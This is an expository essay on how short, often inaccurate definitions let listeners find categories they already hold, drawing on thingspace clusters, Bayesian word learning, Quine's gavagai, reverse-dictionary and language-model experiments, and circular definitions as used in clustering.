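# Natural Abstractions and How Definitions Let Listeners Identify Shared Categories

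## What a definition is, and what a category is

A definition is a set of words, or sometimes a gesture, that one person uses to explain to another what a term means. A category is a grouping of things that a mind treats alike for some purposes, whether or not it has a word for them. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho point out in their psychology survey, *Categorization and Concepts*, that people can recognise and think about the small plastic tubes at the ends of shoelaces without knowing that they are called aglets. How definitions relate to categories is a question for the philosophy of language and epistemology. The relation is puzzling because everyday definitions are very short and many are strictly speaking false, yet people who hear them usually come to think of the right things.

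The best-known case is the definition of a human being. Diogenes Laertius, writing more than five centuries after the supposed event, reports in his collection of philosophers' lives, *Vitae philosophorum*, that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and was applauded for it. Diogenes of Sinope, the Cynic, then plucked a fowl, brought it into the lecture room and announced that it was Plato's man. Plato's followers added "having broad nails" to the definition.

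### What the plucked chicken refutes

Written out, the argument behind the joke is this:

1. Something is human if and only if it is a featherless biped.
2. This fowl is a featherless biped.
3. Therefore this fowl is human.
4. But this fowl is not human.

Since the fowl has two legs and no feathers but isn't human, the "if and only if" claim is false. The argument is valid, but it shows only that having two legs and no feathers isn't sufficient for being human. To show that these traits aren't necessary, Diogenes would have needed a human with feathers or one with a leg missing.

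The audience cannot have learned from the definition that the fowl was not human, because the definition implies that it was. They could already tell people from birds by some richer standard, and they used that standard to judge the definition. Yudkowsky (2008) remarks in *Similarity Clusters* that if people really thought in definitions of this sort, the Platonists would have looked at the bird and agreed that it was a man.

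Plato also probably did not mean the phrase as a full account of human nature. It comes from his dialogue the *Statesman*, in which a visitor from Elea divides up the herd animals to find the herd that a statesman looks after. One route takes him to featherless, two-footed land animals, and a longer one to land animals that are hornless, two-footed and do not interbreed with other kinds. Ben-Asher (2024), in *Herds of Featherless Bipeds*, quotes a scholar's complaint that this makes humans birds without feathers or pigs missing two legs. She replies that the visitor's immediate task is to tell the human herd from the other herds. She also argues that the missing feathers and horns matter to Plato's politics, because animals so poorly protected need cities. One can accept her first point without the second. The formula works well enough for telling herds apart, since plucked fowl, which also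 fit it, do not form herds.

### The jobs a definition may do

So how much the counterexample matters depends on what the definition was for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several purposes a definition can serve.

A person can stipulate a meaning. If someone stipulates that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, then raimexes are rational, and no discovery could show otherwise. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for a similar practice, which keeps the central uses of an existing term and stipulates the rest. In a book on the practice of defining, Hitchcock mentions the designer of a labour force survey, who has to decide which people without paid work count as unemployed. Ordinary usage guides that decision but doesn't determine it.

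A dictionary entry has to match usage throughout. According to the encyclopedia, different dictionaries give different bits of information about the same word and explain it equally well, and how a reader gets from those few bits to a full command of the word is "a large mystery". If the entry contained the whole meaning, two different entries ought to teach two different meanings. Since they do not, the reader must be supplying much of the meaning.

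Philosophers have usually wanted something stricter, namely conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The encyclopedia calls such a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, since somebody else could have held the office first. On the usual view, "water is H2O" is adequate in both senses. Defining a human as a featherless biped is adequate in neither, because a plucked bird is an actual counterexample. Even if nobody had ever plucked a bird, the definition would be intensionally inadequate, because somebody could have.

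Finally, a definition can lead a listener to the thing it defines. Yudkowsky's *Extensions and Intensions* (2008) borrows an illustration from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A chemistry textbook may define lithium as the element whose atomic weight is very nearly 7. Peirce preferred to tell the reader to look among hard, glassy, insoluble minerals for one that turns a flame crimson, then grind it, fuse it, dissolve it and pass a current through the result. The globule of pinkish, silvery metal that appears is lithium. Yudkowsky calls this description a treasure map, which contains no lithium itself but which a reader can follow to obtain some.

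Saul Kripke made a similar point about names. We can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" through the description "the man who murdered X, Y and Z" without making the two synonymous. The description fixes whom the name refers to, but it is still a contingent fact that he committed the murders. Kripke's description must be true of the man it picks out. The definitions Yudkowsky compares to treasure maps can be less accurate, since "feathered flying things" directs people to birds in general even though it is false of penguins.

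### Extension and intension

The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the set of characteristics people use to understand what it applies to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same extension, since both refer to the planet Venus, but they differ in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* uses this pair to show that meaning involves more than extension.

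For a mind, an intension is roughly a test, and the extension is the set of things that pass it. In *Extensions and Intensions*, a person's intension for "tiger" is whatever pattern in the brain sorts incoming sights into tigers and everything else, and the extension is everything the person would call a tiger. A speaker can't convey either in full, because nobody can point to every tiger or put the brain's whole test into words. If the speaker points at just one tiger, the listener may think the word means dangerous animals or yellow things. A short description such as "dangerous yellow-black striped animal" could also fit a giant hornet.

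The characteristics that people associate with a word also don't always determine what they apply it to. Goldstone and colleagues describe research in which people judged that dolphins and whales share many features with fish, such as having fins and living in the ocean, but still classified them as mammals.

### Feature space and clusters

*The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains what a category is by picturing things as points in a space. Each robin, for example, can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its mass on one axis and its volume on the other. Heavier robins tend to be bigger, so the points for many robins fall along a rough line. The correlation is imperfect, so the line has some width and the graph needs both axes. A virus or an aircraft carrier would be very far from the robins.

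We can add an axis for the colour of the breast, others for the shape of the beak and wing, and millions more for the DNA, one for each base. Nobody can draw a graph with that many axes, but it works the same way as one on paper. It is a feature space, with one dimension per characteristic, in which each object is a single point. Yudkowsky calls it "thingspace". Some axes will be redundant, as density is when mass and volume are already included.

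A cluster is a region of this space where objects are dense because their characteristics tend to occur together. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics allow more than a million combinations, but real animals have very few of them. Goldstone and colleagues note that flying, laying eggs and having a beak tend to occur together in animals. Clusters are useful because the rest of the space is empty, so someone who sees that an animal has feathers and a beak can make a good guess about whether it lays eggs.

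Clusters have middles and edges. In Yudkowsky's picture, robins, sparrows, canaries and pigeons are grouped at the centre of the bird cluster, eagles and falcons are nearby, and penguins and ostriches are far from the centre. Psychologists measure something very similar called typicality, which is how good an example of its category people consider a member to be. Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis asked people to list the properties of various members of a category, then counted how many properties each member shared with the others. The count predicted the typicality ratings fairly well. People are also quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs to its category, and they name typical members sooner when asked for examples.

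A person might follow an exact rule and still find some cases better examples of a category than others, so typicality does not by itself prove that the category lacks a strict boundary. Goldstone and colleagues point out that people treat even "triangle" as having better and worse examples. Better evidence about boundaries comes from Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, who asked the same people the same questions about membership on different occasions and got surprisingly inconsistent answers. Psychologists still use rules to explain some categorisation, however. In one successful model, people learn simple rules and memorise the occasional exception, which is roughly how most of us learn that birds fly but penguins don't.

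People can also learn to recognise a cluster from examples alone, without a definition. Michael Posner and Steven Keele made patterns of nine dots, shifted each dot slightly at random, and trained people to sort the distorted versions into categories. The participants never saw the original patterns during training, but they later sorted them more accurately than new distortions. Posner and Keele concluded that people extract the centre of the cluster. Other psychologists hold that people store the individual examples and compare new ones with them.

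Yudkowsky thinks a definition has done its job if it leads the listener to the intended category. He would not object to someone who said that birds are "feathered flying things", because the point of the phrase is "to lead the listener to the bird cluster", and he considers it nitpicking to bring up penguins. A reader who commented on *Extensions and Intensions* argued instead that a real definition must enable any rational agent to sort everything exactly as the speaker does. Few everyday definitions meet that standard. Goldstone and colleagues repeat the familiar example of "bachelor", where "unmarried male" includes five-year-old boys and "unmarried adult male" still includes the Pope. One may use the word "definition" the commenter's way, but then hardly any everyday word would have one, and it would be hard to say what people are doing when they successfully explain a word.

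The picture has weak points. Whether a region is dense depends on how one measures distance, and a participant in the LessWrong rerun of *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* complained that talk of density hides this choice. Scaling each axis to a standard deviation of 1 can make different objects neighbours than scaling each axis to a range of 1. Yudkowsky's map of birds uses a distance that matches the similarity humans perceive, so the map depends partly on the observer. Clusters also depend on what else exists. *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* describes an imaginary world with many finned creatures, most of them mammals, that can all breed with penguins. In that world, penguins would clearly belong with those creatures rather than with the birds.

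### Why mathematical definitions are different

Yudkowsky rightly makes an exception for mathematics. Arbital's *Intension vs. extension* gives the test "does 2 evenly divide x?", which recognises 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Any number that passes is even, because the test defines evenness rather than describing a group of numbers that people had already observed. Someone who claimed that an odd number passed would have made a mistake in arithmetic.

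The other properties of even numbers follow from the definition too. For example, we can prove that the square of an even number is even without checking any squares. People had to observe birds to learn that they lay eggs, because that fact doesn't follow from "feathered flying thing."

Mathematicians sometimes need a definition to fit how a term is already used. Set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}, and they want two pairs to be identical exactly when their corresponding components are, as has always been true of ordered pairs. The definition also has odd, unintended consequences, such as x being a member of a member of the pair. Mathematicians accept these because the definition gives them the property they needed, and from then on they use it to determine what an ordered pair is.

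### Entropy, mutual information and latent variables

We can say exactly what it means for characteristics to "go together", in a way that avoids part of the problem with distance. We start with entropy, the average number of bits needed to state the value of an uncertain quantity, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In Yudkowsky's *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* (2008), a system X has eight equally likely states, so three questions identify its state and its entropy is 3 bits. A system Y with four equally likely states has an entropy of 2 bits. If the four states had probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, one could ask about the most likely state first and need only 1.75 questions on average. The general formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each state and the sum is over all states.

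Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For example, say the states of X are numbered 1 to 8 and those of Y 1 to 4, and the two numbers are always both odd or both even. Identifying the two states separately would take 3 + 2 = 5 yes-or-no questions. But knowing X reveals whether Y is odd or even, so one more question settles Y, and the pair takes only four. The mutual information is 5 − 4 = 1 bit. Having feathers and laying eggs share information in the same sense. Mutual information also does not depend on units, so weighing robins in ounces instead of grams leaves the mutual information between their mass and volume unchanged.

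A latent variable is a quantity in a world-model that nobody observes directly but that explains what they do observe. A world-model is everything a person or system uses to predict its observations. Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* uses the gas law, PV = nRT, as an example. The law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the amount n of it, with R a constant. If someone heats a sealed, rigid flask of gas, the readings on its pressure gauge and thermometer rise together. The gas's temperature explains why, and people know it only through instruments like these. Whether something is a bird can also be a latent variable. People observe only features such as its feathers, beak and song, but supposing that it is a bird explains why those features occur together.

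The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has developed, is the conjecture that the structure of the world favours certain summaries of it, so many different minds would arrive at the same ones. If it is true, a stranger will often already have the cluster a speaker means, because both learned from the same world.

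## How a short definition picks out a category the listener already has

People who hear "feathered flying things" think of birds, including penguins. Three words can't fully describe birds, so the listener must supply most of the information. We can estimate how much by counting the possible categories.

### The counting argument

Suppose we describe objects by two yes-or-no characteristics, whether they have feathers and whether they fly. That gives four kinds of object. A category can include or leave out each kind, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible categories. Adding a third characteristic gives 8 kinds and 256 categories. LessWrong's *Superexponential conceptspace* states the general rule that n characteristics give 2^n kinds of object and 2^(2^n) categories.

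Yudkowsky's *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008) extends the count to forty yes-or-no characteristics. The forty answers fit in five bytes of memory, but they distinguish 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, kinds of object. Any set of these kinds is a possible category, so there are 2^(2^40) possible categories. To specify an arbitrary one, a speaker would have to say whether each kind is in or out, which takes one bit per kind, or about 1.1 trillion bits. If the listener already has 10,000 categories, the speaker needs only log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, to indicate which one is meant. Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry at most about 40 bits, which is enough to choose among 10,000 categories but far too few to describe an arbitrary one.

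Learning from examples runs into the same problem. Yudkowsky borrows a textbook example in which a program learns which days are good for tennis. The sky has three possible values, while temperature, humidity and wind have two each, so there are 24 kinds of day and 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible categories. If the program allows all of these categories, it can never predict anything about a kind of day it hasn't seen, because exactly half of the categories that fit its data include that kind of day. If it considers only rules like "warm and humid", which fix some characteristics and ignore the rest, there are just 109 categories. About seven examples are then enough to find the right one, if each example rules out half of those remaining. But the program can't learn "sunny or warm", because that rule doesn't have the right form. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is nearly all inductive bias,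 meaning the assumptions a learner starts with.

Wentworth and Lorell's *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024) applies the argument to children, who can often learn roughly what a word means from one or a few examples. Suppose a child's visual input is a million bits, and a word could stand for any way of sorting such inputs into two groups. Picking out one of these meanings would take 2^1,000,000 bits, so the child would need far more examples than there are atoms in the known universe. Since children need only a few, they must be considering only a tiny fraction of the possible meanings. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that if a child has already sorted its experience into clusters that don't overlap much, about one example per cluster is enough to attach the words.

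The counting argument shows that the listener must contribute something, but not that they must already have the finished category. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of strings with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. No finite list of examples fully determines that category, but a short computer program does, if both sides agree on how to read programs. Similarly, a listener can build a new category from characteristics they already know. Yudkowsky's invented word "wiggin", for a person with black hair and green eyes, is easy to understand even though nobody had the category before.

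Unlike "wiggin", the phrase "feathered flying things" must help listeners find a category they already have, because they count penguins as members. If they simply combined "feathered" with "flying", they would exclude penguins.

### A definition as evidence

One way to model this is to treat the phrase as evidence of what the speaker has in mind. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each category:

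P(category | phrase) = P(phrase | category) × P(category) ÷ P(phrase)

Before hearing the phrase, the listener gives each candidate category a prior probability, P(category), of being the one the speaker means. The likelihood, P(phrase | category), is the probability that a speaker who meant that category would use this phrase. P(phrase) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the candidates, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

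In this example, a listener has 10,000 categories and at first thinks them all equally likely. The invented likelihoods below give the number of times a speaker would say "feathered flying things" in a million attempts to explain each category.

| Category | Uses of the phrase per million explanations | Probability after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,000 | 95.0% |
| Arrows | 20 | 1.9% |
| Shuttlecocks | 20 | 1.9% |
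| Bats | 2 | 0.2% |
| Penguins | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| The other 9,995 categories | 0.001 each | 1.0% together |

The priors are equal, so they cancel, and the probability of birds is 1,000 divided by the total of about 1,052, or about 95%. It was 0.01% before the phrase, so the phrase supplied about 13.2 of the 13.3 bits. The probability is high even though, on these numbers, only one in a thousand explanations of birds uses the phrase, because explanations of everything else use it far less often.

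The penguin exception can do harm only by making speakers less willing to use the phrase for birds. If half of the speakers remember penguins and say something else, the likelihood for birds falls to 500 and the probability of birds falls to 91%, which is still high enough for the listener to identify the category.

To find how likely it is that the speaker's word applies to a penguin, we can add up the probabilities of all the candidate categories that include penguins, as Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) do for similar questions in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. Birds alone contribute 95%, so the listener can be confident that the word applies to penguins, even though the defining phrase doesn't describe them.

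A listener who took the phrase as a strict test would do much worse. She would reject birds because penguins don't fly, and arrows because most arrows aren't flying at any given time. Xu and Tenenbaum call this approach hypothesis elimination, and they contrast it with scoring each candidate by its probability. A true definition can also be a poor guide. "Animals with a backbone" is true of every bird, but speakers could equally say it of fish or mammals, so it barely changes the odds among them.

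The exception does matter if the listener has a rival category that differs from birds in just this respect. Someone who keeps birds off a runway might treat flying birds as a separate group, because ostriches don't fly into engines. If speakers would use the phrase for that group 2,000 times in a million, the probability that they mean flying birds is 66%, against 33% for all birds, so the listener will probably leave penguins out. The speaker can prevent this by adding "including penguins", since nobody would say that to explain flying birds.

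The result also depends on the listener's priors. In a badminton shop, shuttlecocks might start out a hundred times more likely than any other category. After hearing the same three words, the listener would then assign a probability of 66% to shuttlecocks and 33% to birds.

A real listener has to work out what speakers are trying to do and what their words mean at the same time, without being given the likelihoods. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008), in *Using speakers' referential intentions*, built a Bayesian model that does both. They applied it to records of mothers interacting with their children, and it could also account for experiments in which children learn a word from a single trial.

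### Gavagai

The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that evidence of this kind could settle what a speaker means. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist will naturally write down "rabbit", but the word might instead apply to undetached parts of a rabbit or brief stages in a rabbit's life, which are present wherever a rabbit is. Pointing again doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first need a translation of "same", and Quine thought we could adjust that translation to fit any of the readings.

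In Bayesian terms, "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" have the same likelihood whatever the linguist observes, so evidence can never change the odds between them. Any preference must come from the prior.

One answer to Quine is that people consider only a restricted set of candidate meanings. The psychologist Ellen Markman proposed that children expect a new noun to name whole objects rather than parts, and to name a class in a hierarchy of kinds. These expectations rule out undetached parts and odd collections such as "all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse", one of Xu and Tenenbaum's examples. Xu and Tenenbaum think these constraints help but leave too many candidates. A child who hears "dog" when a Dalmatian runs by still has to choose between Dalmatians, dogs, mammals and animals. Markman also suggested that children prefer categories of intermediate breadth, such as dogs, which are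 known as basic-level categories. But a fixed rule to prefer them would make "Dalmatian" and "animal" harder to learn, and a strict ban on parts would stop children from learning "tail". The restrictions must therefore work like priors, as preferences that evidence can overcome.

However, a learner must favor some sets of objects over others to generalize a word. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a Bayesian learner gave every possible set the same prior, the best explanation of the examples would always be the set containing only those examples. The learner would then never apply the word to anything new.

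Quine could accept all this as psychology. His conclusion was that nothing makes "rabbit" the one correct translation, and the fact that linguists always guess "rabbit" doesn't refute it. In the 1980s the philosopher David Lewis answered that conclusion by arguing that what a word refers to depends partly on how people use it and partly on how eligible the candidates are. A category is more eligible the more natural it is, meaning the more its members really resemble each other. When several candidates fit the use of a word equally well, the word refers to the most natural one. The speakers don't have to know or intend this.

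Hilary Putnam had argued that adding such a condition to our theory of reference only gives us more words to interpret. Lewis replied that the condition itself settles reference, whether or not anyone states it. The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why reference should favour natural candidates. It is also hard to say how natural a category is. Lewis suggested that a category is less natural the longer its definition would be in terms of the fundamental properties of physics. By that measure "rabbit" is very unnatural, and some strange alternatives may be no worse. People also talk about weeds and bachelors, which are hardly natural groupings, so use must often outweigh eligibility in settling reference.

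Speakers and listeners can communicate without Lewis's theory as long as they prefer the same candidates. Xu and Tenenbaum use a prior that favours distinctive clusters, because they expect people to want nouns mainly for natural kinds. People with that preference would usually end up with the meanings Lewis's theory assigns. Showing that two people's candidates correspond would require a separate proof.

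### Learning a word from one or three examples

Xu and Tenenbaum tested how people choose between candidates that all fit the evidence. Their model assumes that examples are drawn at random from the category. Each member of a category with K members then has a 1/K chance of being drawn, so a particular run of n examples has a likelihood of (1/K)^n. Suppose there are ten times as many dogs as Dalmatians. One Dalmatian favours the meaning "Dalmatian" over "dog" by 10 to 1, and three Dalmatians favour it by 1,000 to 1. A learner with a strong prior for "dog" might keep that meaning after one Dalmatian and give it up after three, even though all three are dogs.

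In the first experiment, 22 students at MIT and Stanford helped a puppet called Mr. Frog, who spoke a different language, pick out the objects he wanted. They saw one or three pictures with a made-up name such as "fep", then chose the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The sets of three ranged from narrow to broad. For example, a set could show three Dalmatians, three kinds of dog (a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt), or three kinds of animal (a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig).

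The experimenters then tried a similar game with three- and four-year-olds, using toys. In the first version the children's choices were noisy, perhaps because picking from 24 toys was too much for them. In the next version, with 36 new children, the experimenter held up ten of the toys one at a time and asked "Is this a fep?" The table gives the results for the adults and for these 36 children. It describes the animals, but the figures are averages across the animals, vegetables and vehicles.

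| Examples shown | Adults: dogs of other breeds | Adults: other animals | Children: dogs of other breeds | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Both groups took the word to cover the narrowest familiar category that included all the examples. Ruling out categories that don't fit the examples can't explain why seeing three dogs of one breed changes how people interpret the word, because "dog" fits three Dalmatians as well as it fits one. Repetition can't explain it either. In the last experiment, all the children heard a name three times, but those who saw only one toy still applied the name more widely than the others did. The children had a weaker preference for the basic level than the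 adults, so Xu and Tenenbaum suspect that people learn this preference from experience with words.

The model's numerical fit to the adults' choices is weaker evidence than these percentages, because Xu and Tenenbaum built the set of candidates from the same adults' similarity ratings. They had asked the adults to base those ratings on whatever had mattered in the word game. Because the categories were familiar, the experiments are a good test of how people select among categories they already have, but limited evidence of how people form new ones.

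### Passing on a new category in words

Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, studied categories that listeners did not already have. They recruited 224 people online and paired each "teacher" with a "student". The teacher clicked on 50 pictures of creatures to find out which belonged to an invented species. The two then talked in a chatroom for as long as the student wanted, and afterwards both sorted the same 50 new pictures with the chat hidden. Each of the 50 species had a rule based on one feature, such as wings, thorns or colour, or on several features joined with "and" or "or".

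The students had never seen a labelled example, but they were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers (95% interval 2.7 to 8.2). They also learned their own teacher's version of the category, including the teacher's mistakes. On average, students disagreed with their own teachers about 11.1 of the 50 pictures, compared with 13.5 when the researchers paired them at random with other teachers of the same species.

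The pairs spent 57 seconds less writing relevant messages than the teachers spent studying the pictures. This comparison probably makes language look somewhat faster than it is, because Chopra and colleagues timed the messages only from the first keystroke to sending, and the teachers had to click on every picture whether or not they still needed to.

The students built these categories from parts they already had. Seven yes-or-no features allow 128 kinds of creature and 2^128 possible species, but only 14 rules that require a single feature to be present or absent. A teacher who writes "they have saber teeth" only needs the student to know what saber teeth are and to expect a simple rule. Most of the relevant messages were general statements about the species, like this one, or used words such as "all" and "some". Teachers seldom described individual creatures.

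The conversations went worst when a teacher failed to name a feature the student would have recognised. One teacher described a species of wingless bugs as "like a worm". Another, whose flowers had purple petals or thorns, described "sharp edge branches and some tails". Most other teachers said "wings" or "thorns". The species with the largest gaps between teachers and students had a few teachers like these. So teaching even a new category depends on the listener already knowing the features that define it and on the speaker finding words for them.

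### Reverse dictionaries

A reverse dictionary takes a description and returns the word for it, so it directly tests whether a definition is enough to find a category. According to *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary* (2015), these systems generally compared the user's description with stored definitions and returned the word whose definition was closest.

Such systems had trouble with the way people actually describe things. *Implementing a Reverse Dictionary, based on word definitions, using a Node-Graph Architecture* (2016) reports a test of the OneLook website on 179 words. Given one-line definitions from the Macmillan dictionary, OneLook ranked the right word first 19% of the time. The researchers also asked people how they would describe each word if they had forgotten it but still had the concept in mind. With these descriptions, the success rate fell to 4%.

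Large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, do far better on at least some descriptions. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's LLaMA3-70B on descriptions of everyday objects. They showed the model descriptions paired with the right words, then gave it a new description to complete. It produced the exact word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. Part of the improvement may come from the model learning what sort of answer the researchers wanted.

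The researchers also checked whether the model was merely copying the label it had seen beside a description. They paired a description with a wrong label, such as a random string of letters, and then asked for the word that matched the same description. When the model had seen nothing else, it repeated the wrong label. As the researchers added correct pairs for other objects, it increasingly gave the correct word, so it can't have been simply copying. It may still have seen similar definitions in its training text, since dictionaries are full of them. In further tests, scrambling the word order of a description made the model less accurate, so it wasn't treating descriptions just as unordered keywords. The researchers found similar trends in 66 other models, and the larger ones generally did better.

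These scores can't be compared directly with OneLook's because the words and descriptions were different. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024), which used the same kind of test, concedes that concrete nouns with highly informative descriptions are a favourable case for the models. "Feathered flying things" is much less informative than a dictionary entry. Still, the results fit the idea that a description works much better on a system that already has a rich set of categories than on one that matches it against stored definitions.

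### When the listener finds the wrong category

A definition can't select a category that the listener lacks. If we remove birds from the 10,000 categories in the earlier calculation, arrows and shuttlecocks each get a probability of 38%. The listener can still suspect a problem, because no remaining category would lead speakers to use the phrase more than 20 times in a million. She can ask for more detail, and the speaker can describe birds feature by feature, as the teachers did with their invented species. This only works if she knows what feathers and beaks are. If the speaker has to define those words too, the definitions may eventually become circular.

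Sometimes a phrase fits two similar categories the listener already has. When someone typed "an activity that requires strength and determination" into OneLook, it returned both "exercise" and "work". A person would probably pick one and, if it was wrong, might never find out. If a speaker uses "feathered flying things" to mean all birds and the listener takes it to mean only birds that fly, they will agree about robins, sparrows and eagles, and may not notice the difference until they discuss an ostrich. Researchers studying how often speakers disagree in this way have to ask about such cases directly.

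## Circular definitions and words that must be learned without definitions

A speaker who explains "bird" by mentioning feathers may then have to explain "feather", perhaps as part of a bird's covering. Since a language has a finite number of words, anyone who keeps asking for definitions will eventually come back to a word already used or reach one that nobody has defined. Some circular definitions work well, although people usually treat them as mistakes.

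### When circular definitions work

In Wentworth's *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, a tenant asks a landlord what counts as a big dog. The landlord answers that it is any dog that isn't small, and that a small dog is any dog that isn't big. Suppose nine dogs live in the building. The landlord's answers require each dog to be either big or small, but all 2^9 = 512 ways to divide up the dogs satisfy that requirement.

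Wentworth compares this with a pair of equations:

x = y − 1
y = x/2

Each equation defines one number in terms of the other. Substituting the second into the first gives x = x/2 − 1, so x = −2 and y = −1. The definitions are circular, but they have exactly one solution. If we replace the second equation with y = x + 1, the same substitution gives x = x, which is true of every number, because the new equation only restates the first. The landlord's two definitions also restate each other, which is why they don't determine what either term means.

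Two unknowns therefore need two equations that are not equivalent. Two such equations are usually enough, but some pairs, such as x = y − 1 and y = x + 2, contradict each other and have no solution.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a definition in which all three outcomes occur. Someone is G if he is Socrates, or if he is Plato and is G, or if he is Aristotle and is not G. Socrates is G. Plato is G if we assume he is, and isn't if we assume he isn't. Aristotle is G if and only if he is not G, which is a contradiction. The revision theory of circular definitions treats the definition as a rule for improving a guess. If we start by guessing that everybody is G, applying the definition leaves Socrates and Plato. Applying it again adds Aristotle, and a third application removes him. Socrates remains G however long we continue, so even this definition settles some cases.

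### Clustering step by step

Clustering algorithms, which sort unlabeled data into groups, also start with a guess and revise it. Wentworth points out that they rely on a circular definition, in which a cluster's members are the points that fit it best and its position is the average of those members.

We can use this to improve on the landlord's definitions. Suppose the nine dogs weigh 4, 6, 8, 20, 21, 22, 34, 36 and 38 kilograms. A dog is now big if its weight is closer to the average for big dogs than to the average for small dogs, and small otherwise. A simple algorithm finds groups that fit this definition:

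1. Guess an average weight for small dogs and another for big dogs.
2. Put each dog in the group whose average is closer to its weight.
3. Recompute the average of each group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no dog changes group.

The table shows what happens if we start with the poor guess that small dogs average 4 kilograms and big dogs 6.

| Round | Averages used (kg) | Small dogs | Big dogs | New averages (kg) |
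|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 6 | 4 | 6, 8, 20, 21, 22, 34, 36, 38 | 4 and 23.1 |
| 2 | 4 and 23.1 | 4, 6, 8 | 20, 21, 22, 34, 36, 38 | 6 and 28.5 |
| 3 | 6 and 28.5 | 4, 6, 8 | 20, 21, 22, 34, 36, 38 | 6 and 28.5 |

In the third round nothing changes, so the algorithm stops. The groups and the averages now determine each other. This works because somebody weighed the dogs independently of the definitions.

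If we start with 36 and 38 instead, the algorithm stops with only the three heaviest dogs in the big group. The dogs form three clusters, and with two words the middle cluster has to go with one of the others. As long as there is at least one dog of each size and the big dogs are the heavier ones, these are the only two solutions.

Each solution is locally unique, meaning no other solution is close to it. If we change the averages slightly, from 6 and 28.5 to 7 and 27, the next round produces the same groups and restores the original averages. By contrast, x = y − 1 and y = x + 1 allow x to be 3, 3.01 or anything in between.

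Wentworth argues that a locally unique solution is often enough, because a few remaining possibilities are easy to deal with. Here the landlord only has to add that the 21-kilogram dog counts as big, which is one bit of information. Under the original definitions, the landlord would have had to classify all nine dogs separately. But people who never discuss a middle-sized dog may still settle on different solutions.

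The algorithms Wentworth has in mind can also estimate how spread out each cluster is, but they are circular in the same way. He concludes that if words refer to clusters, their most natural definitions will usually be circular. Even with circular definitions, someone still has to decide how many clusters to look for and which characteristics to measure.

### Learning from a dictionary alone

A dictionary is a large system of circular definitions, but it contains nothing equivalent to the dogs' weights. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked whether someone could learn Chinese using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry would lead the learner to more symbols they didn't understand.

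Harnad thought it would be difficult to learn Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-only dictionary. Cryptologists do something similar when they decipher ancient languages, but they already know a language and a good deal about the world. They can also use word frequencies and guess what the writers were likely to discuss. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a first language this way, even with all of Chinese literature as well as the dictionary.

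A dictionary shows only how words are related to each other. A cryptologist can look for the same pattern of relations in what they already know, but a learner without a world-model has nothing to compare the pattern with. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols get their meaning from something other than more symbols.

Harnad took the problem partly from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself answering messages in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. Searle would not understand Chinese, and he inferred that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) objects to this inference, since a whole system may understand something that the part manipulating the symbols doesn't. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was hopeful that the problem could be solved.

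Harnad's solution was that people learn some words by sorting things they perceive. A child sees horses and other animals, is corrected after mistakes, and gradually learns which features distinguish horses. Harnad suggested that a neural network could do this kind of learning. Once the child has learned "horse" and "stripes" this way, we can explain that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and the child could recognise a zebra on first seeing one.

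Harnad accepted that a machine might be useful without grounded symbols, and gave an automated dictionary as an example. His view is therefore compatible with the success of language models at finding words from descriptions.

Bertrand Russell argued that definitions, traced back far enough, must end in words that people can explain only by pointing. According to the encyclopedia, nothing in the logic of such explanations supports this picture of how we learn language, and Wittgenstein decisively criticised it. The regress shows that people must learn some words without definitions, but not that everyone must start with the same words or that pointing is enough to teach them.

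### How many words a reader needs to begin with

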